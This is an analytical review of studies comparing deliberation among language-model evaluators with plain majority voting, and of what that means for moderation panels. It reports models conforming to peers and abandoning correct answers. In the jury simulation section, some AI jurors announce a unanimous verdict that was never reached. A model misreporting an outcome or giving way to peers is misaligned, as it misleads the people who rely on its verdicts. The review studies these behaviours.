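In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Of those working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The puzzle suits discussion because people who hear the right argument usually recognize that it is correct.

Groups are worse at pooling scattered information. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups in which each member knew some facts that the others didn't. The groups talked mostly about the facts everyone knew, and often missed the option that the combined facts favoured. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

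Discussion can also spread mistakes. Suppose many evaluators, each right 70% of the time, announce their verdicts one at a time and take the earlier ones into account. Once one verdict leads by two, every later evaluator should follow it, even against its own judgment, because the lead is stronger evidence than one opinion. Economists call this an information cascade. The panel settles on the wrong verdict 16% of the time, however many evaluators it has. A majority vote of nine independent evaluators is wrong 10% of the time.

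Groups also tend to become more extreme than their members were at the start, which is known as group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman tested this with mock juries in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). Jurors first wrote down the punitive damages they would award, then deliberated. In about a quarter of the juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down. Similarly, a panel of evaluators who all lean slightly towards banning a comment could favour the ban more strongly after deliberating.

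### A standard protocol

Most experiments with AI models use some version of the following procedure, here with five evaluators.

1. Each evaluator answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. Each evaluator receives the question again, along with its own answer and the other four. The prompt asks it to treat these as advice and give a revised answer.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, with everyone answering at the same time.
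4. The panel takes a majority vote on the last set of answers.

Everyone answers at the same time, so the evaluators don't influence each other's first answers and no single speaker can start a cascade. In later rounds, the group can still move towards whichever answer was more common at first. In a "sparse" variant, each evaluator sees only some of the others' answers. In a "centralized" variant, a single evaluator collects all the answers and writes the revision.

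A natural baseline is to stop after the first step and vote. This takes five model calls, while two rounds of deliberation take fifteen, and the later calls have much longer inputs.

### Deliberation against a plain vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison on seven benchmarks. They used five copies of one small model, either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B or Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one copy, from five copies after two rounds of deliberation, and from a plain vote of the five.

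| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen alone | Qwen, two rounds | Qwen, vote | Llama alone | Llama, two rounds | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
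| Sentence completion (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Human preferences (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Deliberation scored higher on average than a single copy, but the plain vote scored about three points higher than deliberation with both models, and it used a third as many calls. Longer discussions did worse, and after five rounds Qwen's average had fallen to 70.5%, below a single copy's. The centralized variant did worst, scoring 65.5% with Qwen after two rounds.

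Voting's three-point lead with Qwen comes entirely from the 100 arithmetic questions. Without them, deliberation scores 73.4% and voting 73.2%, and deliberation is ahead on four of the remaining six benchmarks. But with Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic. The results give good reason to doubt that this kind of deliberation beats voting, but they don't show that voting is better on every kind of question.

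Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies had favoured deliberation. The software that extracts the final answer from a model's free text can misread a correct response. With an earlier study's method, voting scored 67.0% on the school mathematics questions and deliberation scored 75.3%. When the models had to give their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and deliberation 88.7%. Some of the apparent benefit of deliberation may therefore have come from models stating their answers more clearly the second time.

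The pattern mostly held in further tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored nearly the same on school mathematics (94.3% for voting and 94.0% for two rounds of deliberation). When the researchers gave the copies personas such as "doctor" and "psychologist", deliberation scored 84.2% on medicine and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions. With a different set of personas, deliberation scored far lower than voting on school mathematics (80.3% compared with 93.7%).

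#### The one benchmark of human preferences

The last benchmark in the table, HH-RLHF, is the closest to a norm decision. Each item is a pair of chatbot responses, and the one a human annotator preferred counts as correct. Deliberation beat voting here with both models, which might suggest that discussion suits value judgments better than arithmetic.

The sample is too small to show that deliberation beats voting. Out of 300 pairs, two rounds of deliberation got three more right than voting did with Qwen, and eight more with Llama. The largest lead, 13 pairs, came from Llama after five rounds of the sparse variant, one of nine arrangements the researchers tried. A score near 50% on 300 pairs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so none of these scores is clearly different from the others. When the researchers repeated the test with three copies of GPT-4, voting scored slightly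 higher, at 56.1% compared with 55.8% for two rounds of deliberation.

The scores are also close to chance. If the small models can barely tell which response people preferred, voting and discussion have little accuracy to build on. The prompt may have made this worse by asking which text was "more helpful and/or harmless", since those two qualities can conflict. A useful test would need evaluators that are individually better than chance, a clearer rule and several thousand pairs.

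### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for their results. It treats each evaluator's belief as an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The evaluator answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. If five identical evaluators each start with ten balls, seven of them marked with the right answer, each is right 70% of the time.

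1. All five answer. On average, 3.5 of the answers are right.
2. Each evaluator adds one ball to its urn for every answer given, including its own. It now has 15 balls, and on average 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 of them carry the right answer.
3. Its expected chance of being right is now 10.5/15, which is still 70%.

The same thing happens with any numbers. If the urn holds S balls, a share p of them right, and the evaluator sees N answers from evaluators with the same belief, the expected new share is

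(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The belief still moves in any one discussion. The share rises to 80% if all five first answers are right and falls to 60% if only two are, but the rises and falls cancel out over many discussions.

This result applies to each evaluator's own accuracy, but the panel's vote can still get worse. After the first round all five urns have the same contents, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads every member. In the example, an immediate vote is right 84% of the time and a vote after one round 83%. If the evaluators start with weaker beliefs, equivalent to a single ball each, a vote after one round is right only 78% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but their errors have become correlated.

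The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each evaluator's belief equals the average belief of those whose answers it sees. This is true if the evaluators are identical and all see each other.
- Every answer adds one ball, whether the reasoning behind it is brilliant or absurd.
- Reading the answers doesn't lead an evaluator to rethink the problem for itself.
- Evaluators answer in proportion to their beliefs, instead of always giving the likeliest answer.

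The second and third assumptions leave out most of what people hope to gain from discussion, so the theorem describes exchanging votes better than exchanging reasons. It is still a useful baseline because it shows that discussion doesn't improve accuracy unless something in the exchange favours the truth.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual members from round to round. Between the first and fifth rounds, Qwen's average stayed within about a point on four benchmarks but fell by nine points on formal logic. A single copy of Qwen answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly, but members averaged 54% after one round of discussion, a drop the theory doesn't predict. The cause might be bad arguments or a technical constraint, such as the limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) on each response.

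They also tried a version in which any copy that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 83% after five rounds. No real panel could do this, since it requires an answer key, but the result suggests that copies often reached the right answer and then abandoned it in ordinary discussion. On questions with two options, the method exaggerates the benefit of deliberation, because even an evaluator that switched at random would soon hit the right answer and keep it.

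### What could make discussion favour the truth

#### A correct line of reasoning

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion from a different model. They assume that every response comes from some underlying interpretation of the task, and that evaluators use each other's responses to work out which interpretation is right. An evaluator's belief in an interpretation θ after reading responses z₁ to zₙ is proportional to

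P(θ) × P(task | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

A response can therefore shift beliefs a long way if it makes much more sense under the right interpretation than under any other, whereas in the urn model it would add only one ball. Hu and colleagues conclude that deliberation beats an initial majority vote if at least one evaluator starts with such a response, which they call a seed of correct reasoning. They also report that deliberation was more accurate than majority voting in experiments.

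One seed doesn't seem to be enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose two interpretations are equally plausible at first. One evaluator's response is twice as likely under the right interpretation, and each of the other four is twice as likely under the wrong one. By the formula above, the odds on the right interpretation become 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 to 8. If all five responses had been uninformative, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1. The theorem's stated conditions allow this case.

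Hu and colleagues also assume that the task is more likely under the right interpretation than under a wrong one. This excludes cases where the evidence misleads all the evaluators, which could happen if they see the comment about Dana without the writer's earlier posts.

#### Confidence and variety

In human groups, people can say when they are sure of an answer, and others can give that answer more weight. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to judge faint visual signals. Pairs who could discuss their confidence did better than either member alone, as long as the two had similar eyesight.

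*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the urn model by giving confident answers more weight. If a right answer adds 1.2 balls on average and a wrong one 0.8, the expected belief in the earlier example rises from 70% to about 73% in one round. This improvement requires confident answers to be right more often than unconfident ones, and language models are often confident when wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to report their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use one another's reports.

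They also made the starting answers more varied, by generating ten and choosing five with as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. Together the two changes beat a plain vote on all eight test sets, by 0.5 to 7.1 points for Qwen. However, the vote appears to have used the original model, so the training itself may account for some of the gain. In ordinary deliberation, variety was very weakly related to improvement, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

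Choosing evaluators for variety is less promising when the only options are to ban a comment or keep it. If nine of ten evaluators would keep it, a five-member panel chosen for variety will include the tenth, who then makes up a fifth of the panel instead of a tenth of the group. This helps if the tenth evaluator is right, but it also gives more weight to a careless mistake.

#### Training models to discuss

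In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that evaluators don't rethink the problem. In their version, an evaluator also adds balls to its urn according to its own critique of what it has read. The evaluator's accuracy tends to rise if the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the evaluator already did. These gains shrink each round because the urn keeps getting fuller. The evaluators' answers also become more alike, which reduces the effective number of votes. Together, these effects could explain why discussions often help for a round or two and then do harm.

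The researchers trained models for this kind of critique. A model wrote several solutions to a mathematics problem, read two that usually had conflicting answers, and earned a reward if its next answer was right. As a fair test, the researchers compared deliberation with a vote by five copies of the same trained model. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, one round of discussion raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. With ordinary training, discussion lowered it from 54.2% to 53.6%.

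The average gives equal weight to four tests of different sizes. On the largest, with 500 problems, discussion added only 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from the other three, which are competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each. A few problems can change the score on these sets considerably, although the researchers averaged five runs. The training also requires answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. A platform could instead train evaluators on its moderators' past rulings, but the evaluators might then learn to predict the moderators' habits as well as to recognise good arguments.

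#### Right answers that the majority misses

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give the most detailed account of when discussion helps. They sort questions by what happens in the initial vote. On some, the majority is right. On others, the majority is wrong but at least one member has the right answer, and the researchers call the share of such questions "recoverable headroom". On the rest, nobody is right. The gain from discussion is then

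(headroom × share recovered) + (nobody right × share newly solved) − (majority right × share spoiled)

Suppose the majority is right on 70 of 100 cases, only a minority is right on 20, and nobody is right on 10. If discussion corrects 8 of the 20 and 1 of the 10, it improves on the majority vote only if it spoils fewer than 9 of the 70. When a panel is already very accurate, discussion can correct only a few errors but could spoil many right answers.

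In one of their tests, four slightly altered copies of a small Qwen model answered 300 exam questions. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one copy was right on 84.0%, so picking the correct answer whenever a copy had given it would have added 11.7 points. After five rounds of discussion, the panel was right on 76.3%, and the share of questions on which at least one copy was right had fallen to the same figure. The panel had adopted some of the correct minority answers, and the copies had abandoned the rest.

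Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from discussion or from the final step, in which a model could review the vote. Applying that step to the initial answers raised average accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%. Applying it after three rounds of discussion gave 78.5%, so discussion seems to have added about two points.

Another experiment tested the assumption that every answer counts equally. The researchers matched correct and incorrect explanations for length and removed any mention of the answer. In all four combinations of model and test set, the model favoured the right answer more after seeing the correct explanation than after seeing the incorrect one. So, at least on exam questions, these models respond partly to the quality of an argument and not just to the number of supporters.

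One exam subject was morality, with 60 questions. A vote of 20 runs of the Qwen model scored 30% on them, and ordinary deliberation scored 50%. Most of deliberation's lead over voting across the eight test sets came from this subject. With a second model, OLMo, the vote scored 25% and deliberation 23%. Because the gain did not appear with OLMo, the Qwen result is weak evidence that deliberation helps with moral questions.

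#### Discussing only the uncertain cases

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the positive and negative theories are compatible. Discussion can help when good reasoning has extra influence, but it is neutral among equals who merely count answers. Their system therefore uses discussion selectively. One model answers alone, and the system measures how uncertain it was about the words of its final answer. If it was confident, the process ends. Otherwise a second model challenges the answer, the first model revises it, and more models may join if doubt remains.

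The researchers report accuracy close to that of full deliberation for about 1.3 times the cost of a single model. This might suit a platform, because most comments are easy to judge. But the system never reviews mistakes that a model makes confidently. If a model confidently rates polite insults as harmless, they will all pass without deliberation.

### Critics, judges and assigned roles

The protocols so far give every member the same job, but others assign different roles. In ChatEval, an early system by Chi-Min Chan and colleagues, several evaluators with different personas discuss the quality of a response. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that this improved correlation with human judgments by roughly 10–16% over a single evaluator. That comparison doesn't include a vote without discussion, so some or all of the gain could have come from having several opinions.

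*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested one of ChatEval's arrangements for bias. A "General Public" evaluator gives a verdict, a "Critic" responds, and after further exchanges the General Public's last verdict stands. The researchers found that debate could amplify an evaluator's biases instead of correcting them. Because the prompt encourages the Critic to disagree whether or not the first verdict was wrong, its objections are poor evidence of a mistake, and an evaluator that gives way to them may abandon good verdicts as often as bad ones.

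The study closest to norm decisions is *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025). Two models judged whether a character's behaviour in a short story was acceptable under a particular country's etiquette, then exchanged feedback once and answered again. In 19 of 21 pairings, the models were more accurate after the exchange than a single model answering once, with an average gain of about seven points.

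Two models did better after debate than a single model reviewing its own answer in only 9 of the 21 pairings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a second look at the question, which doesn't require a second evaluator. When a larger model gave the final ruling, the system beat self-review in 20 of 21 pairings, but self-review was done without the larger model's help. A platform that already has access to the larger model would naturally compare the system with that model reviewing its own answer.

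#### A one-sided result against deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reported a much larger failure. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the drafts and picked the best. In the "senate debate", each draft had a defender that made opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o picked a winner. Two cheaper methods had GPT-4o-mini rank the drafts or score them against a rubric. The baseline won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%, although the debate used about two and a half times as many tokens.

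The result is less decisive than it looks from these figures. GPT-4o both chose the baseline's answer and judged which method's answer was better, so it was often deciding whether it agreed with its own earlier choice. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it on only 68% of comparisons. Every question had a researched reference answer, but Kaushal and Singh report win rates instead of the share of answers that were correct. The ranking and rubric methods involve no exchange between evaluators, so only the senate debate tests deliberation.

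The study does support the narrower claim that if a capable model can make the final decision, having weaker models argue in front of it may add little for the extra computation. They may even distract it, since a well-argued case for a bad draft can be more persuasive than the draft itself.

#### Discussion with fixed kinds of moves

A free discussion can go off topic or end in agreement before anyone has tested the main proposal. Prakash (2026) tried to prevent this by adding structure in *From Debate to Deliberation*. Four copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash act as a Framer, who defines the problem, an Explorer, who proposes options, a Challenger, who looks for weaknesses, and an Integrator, who combines the results. Each contribution must be one of 14 types, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a claim to evidence) or "update" (revise one's own position).

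Members first write down their views privately, which protects the initial variety. They then respond to one another, narrow the options and close the session. If they still disagree, a fallback rule determines the choice. The output includes the decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

Prakash compared this structured system with simpler ones on 45 tasks, including software design, policy analysis and risk assessment. On the 40 non-routine tasks, the structured system scored 0.95 points higher for quality than free debate. But a single model scored 0.60 points higher than the structured system overall, using about 1/62 as many tokens. The structured system scored only 5.39 on routine decisions.

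Its best result was 9.56 on hidden-profile tasks, where it beat every alternative. This fits the human research, since discussion helps most when members know different things. But the evidence is limited, because the 45 tasks cover seven areas, with only a handful in each.

Platforms may rarely face hidden profiles unless they split the information among evaluators themselves. A platform can put the comment about Dana, the whole thread and the writer's earlier posts into one prompt, whereas people in a meeting can't merge their memories. Dividing that material among several evaluators for discussion makes sense mainly when it is too long for one model to read carefully, or when privacy rules prevent any one evaluator from seeing everything.

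## Experiments with moral dilemmas, juries and legal questions

Researchers have no answer key for moral questions such as whether a guest behaved badly at a wedding, or whether someone may harm one person to save five. Most experiments on such questions measure how far discussion moves evaluators' verdicts, and in which direction. A few use legal exams or games, which can be scored.

### Blame in 1,000 Reddit disputes

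On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe their own quarrels and commenters decide who was at fault. The forum has no written code, so these are norm decisions about a shared standard of decent behaviour. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The evaluators, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among the forum's five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell.

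In the main experiment, two models gave their verdicts and reasons at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt instructed them to make the correct verdict their top priority and not to change their verdicts just to agree.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Share of posts on which each changed its verdict |
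|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The last column counts all 1,000 posts, including those the pair agreed on at first and so did not discuss. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 posts. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them and GPT-4.1 on six.

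The less flexible model, GPT-4.1, therefore decided nearly every dispute. Its original verdict was the final one in at least 284 of the 290 disputes it settled by discussion with Gemini, and in at least 214 of the 245 it settled with Claude. This can happen whether or not the less flexible model has the better arguments. Suppose two evaluators disagree on a yes-or-no question and discuss it until they agree. If one has a 40% chance of switching in each round and the other a 2% chance, they will end up with the second evaluator's verdict 97% of the time, even if it is wrong.

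GPT-4.1 was also more lenient than the others. In the first round, it blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of disputes, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. A platform that added a lenient, stubborn evaluator to its panel and had the members talk until they agreed could end up keeping many more comments like the one about Dana without changing its rule.

#### Separating inertia from conformity

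Sachdeva and van Nuenen call a model's resistance to revising its own verdict "inertia". To separate it from conformity, they fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict v a score:

θ + φ + α × (1 if the evaluator chose v last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂

Here θ is the evaluator's general tendency to choose v, and φ is how well v suits the dispute, regardless of who is judging. The count n₁ is the number of other evaluators' verdicts for v in earlier rounds, and n₂ is the number already given in the current round. The term α measures inertia, and the two γ terms measure conformity. A higher score means the evaluator is more likely to choose v. Without θ and φ, two evaluators that both cleared the writer in an easy case would appear to be copying each other.

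The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no influence, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing v double.

| | Chose v itself last round | Each verdict for v in earlier rounds | Each verdict for v earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

A 50% chance that GPT-4.1 clears the writer rises to 89% if it did so in the previous round, or to 90% if one other model has already done so in the current round. For Claude, another model clearing the writer in the current round raises a 50% chance only to 51%.

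The inertia figures may overstate how stubborn the evaluators are. The statistical model has no term for an evaluator's stable reading of a particular dispute, so an evaluator that reconsiders and reaches the same view again counts as inert. Allowing for differences between individual debates changed the sizes of the estimates, but the relative differences between models stayed largely the same.

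#### What speaking order did

The same-round column comes from a second version, in which the models spoke in turn and each saw the verdicts given before its own. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. That is lower than the 66% agreement when neither saw the other's answers, so Claude may even have tended to favor a different verdict from GPT-4.1's when it spoke second.

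GPT-4.1 thus hardly ever changed a verdict it had already stated, but it readily adopted another's verdict if it had not yet stated its own. Testing it under only one of the two protocols would have given a misleading picture.

When all three models spoke in turn, they reached agreement in nearly every dispute, but the speaking order affected their verdicts. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of disputes ended with the writer cleared. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Having the models give their first answers simultaneously, as in the standard protocol, avoids this problem in the first round.

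Prompts changed the models' flexibility but not their ranking. When the instructions gave agreement the same weight as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1 showed the largest increase but was still the least flexible. Pairs didn't reach agreement more often, however, perhaps because both members sometimes changed verdicts at the same time and still disagreed. In further tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model (45%) but also failed to reach agreement most often (28–31%), which suggests that an evaluator that often changes its verdict is not necessarily responding to arguments.

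Evaluators also seem more likely to change their choice when no one else in the group supports it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of newer models on moral dilemmas. Four of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, abandoned their initial choice less often when one other group member supported them against two opponents than when all three others opposed them. Solomon Asch found a similar effect in the 1950s, when people compared the lengths of lines alongside actors who gave wrong answers. In the AI test, having an ally also meant facing one fewer opponent, so the support itself may explain only part of the difference.

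Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement and changes in verdicts, but not whether the verdicts improved. The most common view among commenters would be a weak standard for judging this, because the researchers chose posts on which commenters disagreed. They also ran each debate only once, so repeating the debates might change individual outcomes, though probably not the overall pattern.

### A shift towards accepting harm

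Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that discussion moved moral judgments in a consistent direction. They asked six models to rate actions in classic dilemmas, in which someone harms one person to help several others, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The harm is direct in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing a man to his death to save five, and more remote in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch that diverts a train.

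Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus, before each copy gave a private rating. On personal dilemmas, the groups rated the harmful action as more acceptable than the single copies did (coefficient 0.594, standard error 0.05). Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

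The coefficient is not a number of points on the seven-point scale. The researchers used a model of the odds that a rating exceeds a given point k:

ln[P(rating > k) / P(rating ≤ k)] = β × Group − κₖ + (differences between dilemmas)

Group is 1 for ratings after discussion and 0 for solo ratings, and κₖ sets how common high ratings are in general. With a β of 0.594, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale are e^0.594, or about 1.8, times as high after discussion. If a copy working alone would rate an action 5 or higher 30% of the time, it would do so about 44% of the time after discussion.

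The coefficient ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Google's Gemma 3. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly.

If identical copies only counted each other's answers, the martingale result would predict no change on average, so something in these exchanges must have favoured higher ratings. A published transcript suggests a possible cause. It discusses a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first copy gave handing over a child a rating of 2. The next ratings were 3, 4 and 5, and both copies finished the discussion at 6. One then raised its rating to 7 in private. Almost every message praised the previous one, added a point in the parent's favour and kept or raised the rating. Neither copy made a sustained case for refusing.

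One transcript can't establish the cause. The experiment compared a single copy that answered once with groups that wrote for six rounds under instructions to reach consensus. It didn't include a single copy that reviewed its own answer six times, which is needed to test whether the group itself mattered. In the earlier study of etiquette, self-review did about as well as debate between two models, so repeated review is a serious alternative explanation.

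#### How human groups differ

Human groups also accept harm for the greater good more readily than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues compared the causes using a questionnaire that varies whether an action has good results, whether it breaks a moral norm, and whether it requires acting or doing nothing. A person might favour the greater good because they care more about results, care less about norms, or are less reluctant to act. An earlier study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues used the same method and found that people in groups cared more about results but did not change in the other two respects.

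The AI results looked similar when averaged over the six models, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when that had the best results. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to some actions with bad overall results, so greater concern for consequences can't explain their shift. Some of these differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 for GPT-4.1), and with so many comparisons, a few significant results would be expected by chance.

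The researchers also suggest that some models became more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as friends, but their figures for individual models don't clearly support this. Scores for impartial concern didn't rise significantly for any of the six models and fell significantly for three. Scores for willingness to cause direct harm rose significantly for five. Most of these models therefore seem better described as more tolerant of harm than as more impartial.

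#### Why the shift is not yet an error

Calling the shift an error requires knowing the correct rating, and philosophers don't agree on one. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% of academic philosophers rejected pushing the man and 22% accepted it. If the minority is right, the groups may have moved closer to the truth. The models' solo ratings of personal dilemmas averaged below the neutral point of 4, from 2.7 for GPT-4.1 to 3.6 for Alibaba's QwQ, so an increase could mean milder condemnation rather than approval.

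The shift would be an error if the evaluators were applying a rule that settles the matter. If a hospital's code forbade harming one patient to benefit others, for example, a panel that allowed an exception after discussion would be misapplying the code. But the researchers asked what was morally acceptable, and a model might judge that separately from what a written rule requires. The results therefore don't establish that the same shift would occur in content moderation, though a platform could easily check by comparing the rate of bans before and after discussion.

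The shift doesn't always go in the same direction. On a separate set of dilemmas about harm through inaction, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups favored the greater good less than single copies did. A developer therefore can't correct for deliberation by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

### A simulated jury of twelve

The copies in Keshmirian and colleagues' groups converged easily. Ersoz (2026) found nearly the opposite in *12 Angry AI Agents*, a simulation of Sidney Lumet's 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murdering his father. Twelve copies of a model each played one of the jurors, with a personality, a set of biases and the full case file. They voted every twelve turns and stopped when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

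Ersoz tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout in three versions, with three runs of each. The table shows the average number of times a juror changed its vote during a run.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned starting votes, 11–1 for guilty | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes and an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. The other, a Llama jury with no assigned votes, acquitted. The jurors cited most of the evidence that matters in the film, but seldom changed their votes because of it.

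The film is an odd standard of comparison because it is fiction and its plot depends on an unlikely event. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the majority on a real jury's first ballot nearly always prevailed, and that only about one jury in twenty failed to reach a verdict. The lone dissenter's failure to convert the other eleven is therefore quite realistic, but it is unusual that the dissenter didn't give in either. The character descriptions probably contributed to this, since they call the dissenter "unshakeable" and describe one of his opponents as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, so models had to be stubborn to stay in character.

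Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it had more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards responses people prefer. This is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training. Even the differences in the table are rough estimates, because there were only three runs per version. The simulation also covers only one case, as did the mock trial with AI jurors that the University of North Carolina's law school held in 2025.

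Some jurors, particularly those running on Llama, announced a unanimous verdict that the jury hadn't reached and wrote an ending to the scene. However AI juries compare with human ones, a platform that took its panel's decision from a summary of the discussion could record a consensus that never existed. Ersoz avoided this by collecting each vote separately in a fixed format.

### Courtroom procedure on legal questions

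Legal exam questions have official answers, so they allow a direct test of whether a changed verdict is a better one. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, used 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 250 from each of five sets. Four sets covered Swiss and international law, Japanese civil law, American tax law and privacy policies, and the fifth tested logic. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question alone and under three procedures:

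- In ordinary deliberation, three copies followed the standard protocol, with two rounds of revision.
- In the courtroom procedure, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied and a judge decided.
- In the "parrots" procedure, one copy defended its answer against four kinds of critic, all played by a second copy. One critic questioned definitions, for example, and another looked for logical flaws.

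Average F1 scores for the four methods were within 1.5 points of one another. Each procedure gave a different answer from the single model on roughly 7.5% to 10% of questions. When two methods disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a procedure is more accurate than the single model only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements.

| Procedure | Model calls per question | Share of disagreements in which it was right |
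|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deliberation | 9 | 51.9% |
| Courtroom | 4 | 47.0% |
| Parrots | 3.5 on average | 42.6% |

If ordinary deliberation disagreed with the single model on 10% of questions, a 51.9% win rate on those questions would make it only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the single model, while using nine times as many calls. At the same rate of disagreement, the parrots procedure would be about 1.5 points less accurate than the single model.

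Steging and colleagues emphasise that the procedures solved questions the single model missed, and missed others that it solved. That would be useful if someone could tell in advance which questions need discussion. But a model can also give a different answer simply because it is run again. On the 250 privacy questions, three copies that voted without discussion disagreed with the single model on 8 and were right on 6 of those. With two rounds of discussion, they disagreed with it on 15 and were right on 11. The panel therefore got three more questions right with discussion than with a plain vote, a difference too small to rule out chance.

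A panel can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Under one privacy policy, an app could collect "geolocation data", with GPS as an example, and the question was whether this covered location data from WiFi. The official answer is yes. The single model answered no because the policy didn't mention WiFi. Three copies in ordinary deliberation voted 2–1 for yes, but one of the yes votes was based on a passage about phone numbers that wasn't in the clause. The courtroom judge also answered yes, on the relevant ground that the definition covered any information about a device's position. This difference in reasoning could matter to a platform that has to explain its decisions to users.

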